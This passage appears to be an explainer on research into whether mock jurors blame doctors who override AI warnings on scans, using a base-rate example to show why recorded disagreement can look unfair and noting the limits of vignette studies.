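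The last result suggests that a record of the disagreement may be unfair to the doctor unless the court also learns how often the system is wrong. Suppose an algorithm flags 100 scans and only 10 contain bleeding. A radiologist who rejects all 100 warnings makes 90 correct decisions and 10 mistakes, but only the mistakes are likely to lead to lawsuits, and in each the jury sees a correct warning that the radiologist rejected. A rejected cancer dose would be even harder to judge, because no later scan can show that it would have worked.

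The results of both studies show that doctors may have a legal reason to agree with an algorithm even when their own judgement is better. However, the percentages can't be used to predict verdicts, because participants read short written stories, without lawyers, expert witnesses or discussion with other jurors.
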